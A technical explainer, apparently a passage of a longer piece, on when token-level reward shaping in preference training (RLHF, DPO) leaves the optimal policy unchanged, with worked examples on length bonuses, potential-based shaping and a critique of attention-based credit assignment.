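# When token-level reward shaping preserves or distorts what preference training optimizes

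## What does preference training optimize, and where do token rewards enter?

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgments, made by people or another AI model, about which of two responses is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a recipe with three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to the judgments so that it can score new responses. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

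Preference training normally gives one score to the whole response. But a language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and one score for several hundred tokens gives little information about which of them helped. Many training methods therefore add smaller rewards for single tokens or reasoning steps. These rewards can speed up learning, but they can also change what the model learns to do, for instance by giving longer answers more reward. To tell whether they do, we first need to state exactly what training optimizes without them.

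### Writing as a sequence of decisions

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual formal picture. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token appended, and the process stops when the model writes a special end token. The only randomness comes from the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

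The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree. A partial response contains its own history, so exactly one path leads to it from the prompt, unlike in chess, where different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

A toy case will be useful throughout. Someone asks whether a shop opens on Sundays, and only three responses are possible: "No", "Yes" and "Yes, until noon". The tree splits at the first token into "No" and "Yes", and the "Yes" branch splits again, into stopping or continuing with "until noon" (which can count as one token). Suppose the model starts out giving "No" and "Yes" a probability of 0.5 each, and after "Yes" continues with probability 0.4. Then the longest response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The probability of a response is always such a product, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

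$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $T$ is the number of tokens in $y$, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$.

The tree describes a model that writes a single response. When a model calls tools or browses the web, the environment's replies are random and the model sees only part of the environment's state (Zhang, 2026, *From Reasoning to Agentic*), so the tree no longer describes the process accurately.

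### Scores from comparisons

To turn "this one is better" into numbers, most preference training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, the sequence reward $R(x, y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big)$$

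where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable.

This is only a rough assumption about people, but it correctly implies that raters disagree more about close calls. A small human study in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows the pattern. Raters agreed with each other 65% of the time when two summarization systems were close, with one winning 58% of comparisons, and 87% of the time when one system won only 17%.

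Now add a number $c(x)$ to the score of every response to the same prompt. Every exponential in the formula picks up the same factor $e^{c(x)}$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_1)+c(x)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)+c(x)} + e^{R(x,y_2)+c(x)}} = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

No amount of comparison data can determine the absolute level of the scores for a prompt, so a 7 on one prompt need not be better than a 3 on another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

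### The objective and its solution

Simply maximizing the learned score would be a mistake. The reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it saw in training, and a policy under enough pressure will find strange responses that it overrates. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the one from which training starts. The objective, for each prompt, is

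$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and it is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

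Unusually for machine learning, this problem has an exact solution that fits on one line:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(R/\beta)$, and divides by whatever number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is older than language-model training, and the proof that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give is short. Take logarithms of the solution and solve for the reward, which gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Put that into the objective, and the terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

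$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The remaining divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

In the shop example, let the three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and set $\beta = 1$:

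| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(R) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| "Yes" | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| "Yes, until noon" | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The optimal policy gives the best response just over half the probability and nets 1.03. The reference model nets 0.70, and a policy that always gave the best response would net only 0.39, a reward of 2 minus a divergence penalty of 1.61. A smaller $\beta$ would shift more probability to the best response, and a larger one would keep the policy closer to the reference.

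The prompt-only constant $c(x)$, which the comparisons cannot determine, also has no effect on the optimal policy. Adding $c(x)$ to every reward multiplies every entry in the fourth column by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels this factor.

The proof of this result assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real network may end up with a different policy after a finite amount of training. The proof also requires $\beta > 0$. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as the field has moved toward training on checkable answers in mathematics and code, and that many such setups omit them. Without the penalty, any policy that produces only top-scoring responses is optimal, and there may be many such policies.

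### The penalty is already a token reward

Since the logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over tokens, so is the log-ratio inside the KL penalty:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text before token $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the log-ratio of that token. The log-ratio of a complete response is exactly the sum of the log-ratios of its parts. In the shop example, the optimal policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.821 as the first token, against 0.5 in the reference model, for a log-ratio of 0.496. It then gives "until noon" a probability of 0.644, against 0.4, for a log-ratio of 0.477. The two add up to 0.973, the log-ratio of the complete response.

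Training code routinely uses this split. In the usual arrangement, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to each token as the model writes it. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a token-level reward that developers often add to the sparse score, which is how it looks in the code. But the objective above already includes the penalty, and dividing it among the tokens leaves its total for every response unchanged. This token reward only keeps the policy near the reference and, as Chan and colleagues observe, carries no information about how to raise the score.

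The penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it shifts as training proceeds, while reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) works through the gradient and finds that this causes no problem. Differentiating the log-ratio produces an extra term proportional to the gradient of the policy's total probability. That gradient is zero because the total is always one.

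### Two ways to train

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic RLHF. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the algorithm then makes some of the tokens in them more likely and others less, limiting how far any single update can go. With $\rho_t$ again the token's log-ratio, the reward for the token at position $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta\, \rho_t + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

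so the whole sequence reward lands on the last token. To get a signal for earlier tokens, PPO trains a second network to predict, from each partial response, how much reward is still to come. This expected future reward is the value of the state. A token's advantage is the expected future reward after choosing it minus the value before, and PPO raises the probability of tokens whose estimated advantage is positive. Developers nearly always leave out discounting, the habit in other reinforcement learning of counting later rewards for less. With discounting, a final reward would be worth less at the end of a long response than at the end of a short one.

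Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimal policy without a reward model and without having the model write anything during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues start from the rearranged solution, $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put it into the Bradley-Terry formula. The term with $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, which is fortunate because computing it would mean summing over every possible response. What remains is a loss on pairs. Write $y_w$ for the response that the rater preferred, $y_l$ for the other one, and $h(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Then the loss is

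$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Minimizing the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. DPO treats each response as a single choice, and Wang and colleagues note that its update gives every token in a response the same weight. However, each response's log-ratio is still a sum of per-token log-ratios, which are called implicit token rewards.

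### Why one late reward is hard to learn from

Suppose a model writes a twenty-line solution to a math problem, makes a mistake in line four and gets the wrong answer. The only feedback is a low reward at the end. The credit assignment problem is working out which tokens or steps led to that reward.

The simplest approach is to give every token in a response the same advantage. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this family, does this, and so does GRPO, a popular method for training reasoning models that does without PPO's value network. The three good lines before the mistake are then penalized as much as line four. Over enough samples this evens out, because good opening lines also appear in solutions that succeed, but the signal is noisy and training needs a great many samples. Zhang calls the uniform treatment a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses, but responses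 have grown longer. Zhang gives about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and from 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged some 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. At that length, one bad tool call in turn 3 causes dozens of sound actions after it to be penalized too.

PPO's value network is meant to help, but it has to learn its predictions from the same late reward. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, a 2023 paper, argues that near the start of a response, the estimates of future reward may mostly reflect upcoming KL penalties and very little of the actual goal. This argument seems to rely on discounting, which shrinks a distant final reward, so it is weaker for the undiscounted training that is now standard. Even without discounting, it is still hard to predict the final reward from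 the first few tokens of a response.

Designers may therefore want to reward the model earlier in the response. They might divide the final score among the tokens, score each reasoning step with a separate model, or base rewards on estimates of how likely the response is to succeed. Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main contribution is a new way of assigning credit in language-model training.

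Any such addition can change the optimal solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(R/\beta)/Z$. In the shop example, a flat bonus of 0.5 for each finished response changes nothing, since it is a prompt-only constant. But a bonus of 0.5 for each token raises the optimal probability of "Yes, until noon" from 0.53 to 0.65, even though no rater's opinion of it has changed. Reinforcement learning has long had a method for adding rewards without changing the solution, called potential-based shaping. It assigns a number to each partial response and bases each token's reward on the difference between successive numbers. Whether a given token reward for a language model fits that form is often less obvious than its designers suppose.

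## Which added token rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged?

In the best-known failure of reward shaping, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added a reward for driving towards the goal but no punishment for driving away. The program learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point, because on each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

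Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* with a few positions in a row and a goal at the far end. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back together earn (3 − 1) − 1 = 1. An agent can then collect unlimited reward by stepping back and forth, so heading for the goal is no longer the best plan. Subtracting 3 for every move away from the goal fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

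### Differences that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, add the reward

$$f(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, equal to 1 if there is no discounting. In Klassen's row of positions the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. It holds for any choice of potential, good or bad, and for any rule by which the environment moves from state to state.

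The proof adds up the extra rewards over one episode. Suppose the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. Then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the episode starts, which the agent does not control. If episodes go on forever and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. All behaviours from the same start then gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If episodes end, the potential of the last state remains in the sum, and the proof works only if that potential is zero or otherwise the same however the episode ends.

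Klassen gives another proof using Q-values, the expected future reward after each possible action. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so their ranking doesn't change. For some algorithms, shaping is therefore equivalent to starting with different Q-value estimates. Shaping also lowers every policy's value in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. This shift suggests setting the potential $\Phi(s)$ to the expected future reward under the best policy. Every state then has a value of zero after shaping, and an agent needs to look only one step ahead to see which action is best.

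A bad potential can slow learning, but it cannot change which policies are optimal. Müller and Kudenko (2026) rely on this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, where they train a potential for robot tasks on pairwise image comparisons from a small, cheap vision-language model that makes a fair number of mistakes. Those mistakes could change the task if the comparisons were used directly as the reward.

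### What the necessity result claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. According to their abstract, any other change to the reward can lead to a worse policy unless we assume more about the Markov decision process (MDP), a formal description of an environment's states, actions, transitions and rewards. The exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive number, which also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. So any added reward that is not a difference of potentials makes a wrong policy optimal in some environment, though not necessarily in every environment.

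An added reward that is not potential-based can still leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular environment. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the existing proofs that a potential is necessary rely on constructed counterexamples, especially particular transition probabilities. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has to use a potential to guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, but one who knows it well has more freedom. For instance, an extra penalty for driving into a wall changes no optimal policy if driving into the wall was already suboptimal.

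In text generation, we know the environment's transitions because the next state is always the existing text plus the chosen token. This very strong further assumption lets us say exactly which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### On a tree, the label "potential-based" is empty

Take any added token reward $f$ that depends only on the text so far and the next token. It might be a length bonus, a score from another model or random numbers fixed in advance. Define the potential of a partial response as the sum of the added rewards on the way to it:

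$$\Phi(x, y_{\le t}) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} f(x, y_{<i}, y_i)$$

and set the potential of the bare prompt to zero. Then the reward for the next token is the potential after it minus the potential before it. So every such reward is already a difference of potentials. (With a discount the running sum needs rescaling at each step, but the argument is the same.)

This works because exactly one path leads to each partial response, so the running total of added rewards along that path can serve as its potential. In the shop example, if a designer adds 0.3 for "Yes" and another 0.2 for "until noon", the potential is 0.3 after "Yes" and 0.5 after "Yes, until noon". The bicycle could return to the same place with more reward than it had when it left, so that place had no single running total.

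Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potential shaping to conservative vector fields. Gravity is one such field, because an object that moves around a closed loop gains no net energy from it. A field that adds energy around a loop has no potential. A tree has no loops, so no reward on a tree can lack a potential for this reason.

A bonus of 0.2 for each token is therefore "potential-based" too, with a potential of 0.2 times the number of tokens. But it rewards longer responses, and the theorem does not guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because long and short responses end at different potentials. For text, whether shaping preserves the optimal policy depends on the last term of the telescoping sum, which is the potential at the end of the response.

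### The condition at the end

Grześ illustrates the problem with an example that has two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the reward for entering the first is $1000\gamma$ and for the second $100 + 10\gamma$. The first ending therefore has the higher shaped reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or roughly 0.1, as practically every discount factor in use does.

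The fix is to set the potential of the final state to zero and keep the shaping reward on the last step. That reward then cancels whatever the agent has gained or lost from shaping along the way. Without discounting, any other constant also works if it is the same at every ending. In earlier work, Grześ suggested leaving out the last shaping reward instead, but now shows that this fails because the same mismatch can occur in the states just before the endings.

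This condition holds automatically in a maze with one exit. A language model has as many endings as there are responses, so the designer has to enforce the condition. It also applies to responses that hit the length limit, because Grześ counts any state where an episode stops as an ending. If the training code resets the potential only when the model writes an end token, a response that hits the limit keeps the shaping reward it has accumulated. When potentials are positive, this rewards the model for running to the limit instead of finishing its response.

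In Müller and Kudenko's robot tasks, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, but shaping subtracts the agent's potential on the same step. They keep all potentials below 0.9 so that the total reward on that step stays positive. Without this cap, the sum over the episode would still be correct, but an agent that is still learning might come to avoid the last step.

### The added-return test

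We can now drop potentials and look only at totals. Let $F(x, y)$ be the added return, the sum of all added token rewards over the finished response $y$. Training with the added rewards means maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y) + F(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

which has the same form as the original objective, with $R + F$ in place of $R$. Its solution is therefore

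$$\pi_F(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(R(x,y)+F(x,y))/\beta}}{Z_F(x)}$$

Dividing it by the original optimal policy gives

$$\frac{\pi_F(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)} = e^{F(x,y)/\beta}\,\frac{Z(x)}{Z_F(x)}$$

The two policies agree when this ratio is 1 for every response that the reference model can give. That happens exactly when $F(x,y) = \beta \log\big(Z_F(x)/Z(x)\big)$, where the right-hand side does not depend on the response. So with a KL penalty, the optimal policy is unchanged if and only if the added return is the same for every response the reference model can give, though it may differ between prompts. Responses with a reference probability of zero do not matter, since the penalty rules them out.

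The derivation depends only on the total added reward for each response, not on how that total is divided among tokens. It therefore covers a grader who reads the whole response before scoring its steps. Those scores depend on later text, so a partial response has no potential, but a finished response still has a total. The test does not directly cover added rewards that depend on the policy's own probabilities or on the other responses in the same batch, because a response's total then changes during training.

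The ratio also bounds how much the optimal policy can change when the test fails. If the added returns for a prompt differ by at most $\delta$, then no response's probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, that limit is about 11% for $\beta = 1$ and a factor of 2.7 for $\beta = 0.1$. The effect on the optimal policy depends on the size of the bonus relative to $\beta$, so a bonus that is small compared with the rewards may still change the policy substantially.

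### Three responses and a length bonus

Consider a prompt with three possible responses, to which the reference model gives equal probabilities. Response A has a reward of 1 and is two tokens long, B has a reward of 0 and is also two tokens long, and C has a reward of 0.5 and is four tokens long. Set $\beta = 1$ and add a bonus for each token:

| Response | Tokens | Reward | Optimal probability, no bonus | Bonus of 0.2 per token | Bonus of 0.5 per token |
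|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

With a bonus of 0.2, the added returns are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and the totals become 1.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Response A is still the most likely, but C becomes more likely than before. With a bonus of 0.5, the totals are 2, 1 and 2.5, and C becomes the most likely response. The average original reward falls from 0.66 to 0.64 and then to 0.60, while the average length rises from 2.6 tokens to 2.8 and then 3.1. The bonus changes the odds only between responses with different added returns, so A stays 2.7 times as likely as B, which has the same length.

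The smaller bonus looks fairly harmless at $\beta = 1$ but not at $\beta = 0.1$, where adding 0.2 per token would raise the optimal policy's probability of C from 0.7% to 27%.

To satisfy the test, a designer could keep the bonus on every token but the last, and subtract the total on the last token. The two-token responses would then earn +0.2 and −0.2, and the four-token response +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 and −0.6. The added rewards sum to zero for every response, so the optimal probabilities are again 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The intermediate tokens still carry a reward, though it is not very useful here.

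Shaping rewards can also introduce unintended goals other than length. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write shaping rewards for small grid games, with tasks such as fetching a key and opening a door. The rewards did not have the potential-based form, so they were not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Wang, Tang and colleagues point out that a bonus for every step can favour longer games. A bonus that the agent can collect only once cannot accumulate, but it can still change which policy is optimal.

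The same holds for text. Suppose a designer adds 0.3 the first time a response cites a source. This adds 0.3 to the return of every response with a citation, however many it has, and nothing to the others, so the bonus fails the test. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the odds of any response with a citation relative to any without one by about 20. If the raters had already rewarded citations as much as they thought right, the model will now cite too often.

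A shaping reward without a guarantee can still help. In one of the grid games, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time with a shaping reward that the language model had revised after seeing diagnostics from short training runs. In another, average success was 64% without shaping and 38% with a shaping reward written in one attempt, although results varied widely between runs. Agents trained for a limited number of episodes, so these figures reflect both the optimal policy and how hard it was to find. If an agent almost never reaches the goal, a slightly distorted objective can't lower its success rate much.

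### Without a KL penalty, only the winners matter

Without the KL penalty, as in much training on checkable answers, every policy that produces only top-scoring responses is optimal. The condition is therefore weaker, and the set of optimal policies stays the same if and only if the responses with the highest $R + F$ are exactly those with the highest $R$. In the three-response example, any bonus below 0.25 per token meets this condition because A still scores highest, whereas every nonzero bonus changes the optimal policy when there is a KL penalty.

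Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and that many different responses are correct. The set of optimal policies then stays the same if and only if all correct responses have the same added return and every wrong response has an added return less than 1 above that level. A designer may well accept the weaker guarantee that whatever the new objective favours is still correct.

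Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state this weaker demand precisely. They study agents that act in steps, such as calling a tool or running code, and receive a reply after each step. A history is everything the agent has done and seen so far. At each history $h$, let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the set of actions from which the agent can still achieve the highest expected outcome reward, and let $\mathcal{A}_{S}(h)$ be the corresponding set for the sum of all remaining process rewards. Their Proposition 5.1 states that every behaviour that is optimal for the process rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if

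$$\mathcal{A}_{S}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{at every history } h$$

The proof follows mostly from the definitions. If some action is best for the process rewards but not for the outcome, an agent that optimizes the process rewards may choose it. This can happen even if that action only ties with the right one, since the process rewards then favor neither.

The condition compares cumulative values, meaning everything the agent can still collect, and not the score of the next step alone. A step with a low score can be the right one if it leads to higher scores later. Wu and colleagues warn especially about scores that depend only on the latest reply. After the same search result, the agent may need to search again if it has little other evidence, or answer if it has plenty, and a score that ignores the earlier evidence can miss the difference. Wu and colleagues also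 say that the best action under the process rewards is still a right one if every cumulative process value differs from the outcome value by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best one.

The condition requires every policy that is optimal under the new rewards to be optimal under the original ones, but not the reverse. For example, we could add a bonus per token to the right-or-wrong rewards, small enough that even the longest response collects less than 1 in total. Every optimal policy would still answer correctly wherever it can, so the condition would hold. But the longest correct answers would now earn the most reward, which favors writing until the length limit. The condition allows this because it protects only the outcome reward.

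It also does not carry over to training with a KL penalty. The bonus of 0.2 per token in the table keeps A ranked first, which is all that Proposition 5.1 requires, but it moves nine percentage points of probability to C.

Wu and colleagues trained transformers to test whether the choice of reward matters for trained models as well as for ideal ones. In their task, the model chooses tools to identify a hidden target, and the exact optimal policy is known. Outcome rewards and process rewards led to different decision rules. When the researchers brought the process reward closer to the ordering implied by the outcome, the models' learned decisions moved in the same direction.

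When agents receive random replies, two runs with the same actions can end differently. The terminal condition is still sufficient, so the optimal policy does not change if the added return is the same for every history that can occur. But the condition is no longer necessary, because an added reward may vary with the random reply as long as its average for each action stays the same.

### How a discount creates a length incentive

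Language-model training nearly always uses $\gamma = 1$, but shaping code from other areas of reinforcement learning may include a discount. This makes two mistakes possible, each of which adds a reward or penalty for length.

Suppose all potentials end at the same nonzero constant $C$. Without discounting, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With discounting, the term that remains at the end is $\gamma^N C$, which depends on the response length $N$. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 1$, a response of 100 tokens gets an extra reward of 0.37 and one of 500 tokens gets 0.007, so shorter responses have an advantage that doesn't come from the raters' preferences. If $C = -1$, the term is a penalty that shrinks with length, which favors longer responses. Only a final potential of zero leaves the optimal policy unchanged for every discount factor.

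The other mistake is to use one discount in the shaping reward and another in the return. Wu and colleagues note that the two must match. Suppose the shaping reward uses $\gamma = 0.99$ while training simply adds up the rewards, and suppose the final potential is correctly set to zero. The sum is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

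Each partial response now subtracts 1% of its potential from the total reward. If the potentials estimate the chance of success and stay around 0.5, a 400-token response loses about 2 points, twice the reward for a correct answer. If the potentials are negative, which is common when they come from a reward model with an arbitrary zero point, the same formula rewards the model for continuing to write. In either case the amount per token is tiny, so a developer looking at individual token rewards would probably not notice it.

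### What comparisons leave open

So far the question has been which changes to a reward preserve a policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask it for policies and for data alike. Given perfect and unlimited data of some kind, which rewards would still fit equally well? Their results assume an environment with finitely many states and a discount below 1, and their definition of a potential already requires it to be zero at terminal states. A trajectory is one complete run through the environment, which for text corresponds to a prompt with a finished response. Leaving aside transitions that can never occur, their catalogue includes these results:

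| What we know or compute | Changes to the reward that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| The exact total reward of every complete trajectory | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start |
| Preferences between gambles over complete trajectories | The same, plus multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
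| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | None |
| The optimal policy with an entropy bonus | Any potential shaping, plus shifting reward between an action's possible results while keeping its average |
| The set of all optimal policies, without a bonus | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |

The entropy bonus in the fifth row rewards a policy for staying random. It is closely related to the KL penalty, since adding $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the reward turns the entropy-bonus objective into the KL-penalized one. In text, each action has only one possible result, so with the entropy bonus, potential shaping is the only added reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This agrees with the added-return test, although Skalse and colleagues assume discounting, so their theorem does not strictly cover the undiscounted objective above.

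The last row allows far more changes because, without regularization, the reward can change in almost any way as long as the best actions stay best. With regularization, even doubling every reward changes the optimal policy, since this is equivalent to halving $\beta$. In the three-response example, doubling the rewards would raise the probability of A from 0.51 to 0.67.

"Noisy comparisons" in the catalogue follow the Bradley-Terry model. How often raters disagree reveals how much better one response is than another, while perfectly consistent raters would reveal only which is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, so real comparisons will reveal less about the reward. Their comparisons may also pair trajectories with different starts, so all starts share one constant. Preference data for language models normally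 compares responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant.

Ordinary preference data compares only finished responses, so it can determine each response's total reward, up to a constant for the prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends only on the total. Two reward models that place the same total on entirely different tokens can therefore fit the same comparisons equally well. If raters instead compared partial responses or single steps by the reward within them, their choices would determine the reward for each token.

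## Does spreading one reward over the tokens change what is optimized?

Since preference data leaves open how a response's total reward is divided, developers can cut the reward model's single score into shares and pay them out along the response. Suppose token $t$ earns the share $w_t R(x,y)$, and the score no longer arrives at the end. Compared with ordinary training, the added return is

$$F(x,y) = \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t - 1\Big) R(x,y)$$

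If the weights sum to one for every response, the token rewards add up to the original reward, so the optimal policy stays the same, with or without a KL penalty. This holds even for random weights that sum to one, and for the common baseline of giving each of the $T$ tokens an equal share, $1/T$. With equal shares, each token of a long response gets less reward than each token of a short one with the same score, so length adds no reward.

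The published methods differ in how they choose the shares, and not all of them add up to the original score.

### Shares from the reward model's attention

Attention Based Credit (ABC), a method from Chan and colleagues, divides the reward among tokens using the reward model's attention weights. Reward models are usually transformers, networks in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions. Attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, determine how much each position contributes. ABC treats them as a sign of which tokens mattered for the score.

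After the policy writes a complete response, the reward model scores it from its representation of the final token. ABC then takes the last layer's attention weights from that final token to every other token, averaged over the layer's attention heads. It discards the weights on the prompt, rescales the rest to sum to one, and multiplies each by the score. This adds almost no computation because the reward model already computes the attention weights, but the policy and the reward model need to split text into tokens in the same way.

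The guarantee depends on the rescaling. Suppose a short response scores 1 and receives 60% of the attention, with the rest going to the prompt, while a longer response scores 0.8 and receives 90%. Without rescaling, the short response's shares would total 0.6 and the longer one's 0.72, so the worse response would get more reward.

Attention weights cannot be negative, so every token's share of the reward has the same sign as the score. If an answer with a positive score contains one bad sentence, the tokens in that sentence also receive a positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which makes the token rewards less informative but does not change their total.

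### A potential that depends on the ending

Chan and colleagues claim that ABC is equivalent to potential-based shaping and therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their ICML 2024 abstract repeats the claim. Their proof defines the potential of a partial response as the final score times the sum of the attention weights so far.

But the final score and the weights both come from the finished response, so a partial response has no single potential. In the shop example, "Yes" scores 1 and "Yes, until noon" scores 2. In the short response, "Yes" gets all the attention and a reward of 1. In the longer one, it might get a quarter of the attention and a reward of 0.5. The same first token after the same prompt therefore gets a different reward depending on what follows. Chan and colleagues define the final score using the completion the model would write from the current text, but this makes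 the potential depend on the policy, which changes throughout training.

Even if we accept this potential, it fails the condition at the end of the response. The weights sum to one by then, so the final potential equals the score, which differs between responses.

### Counting the score twice

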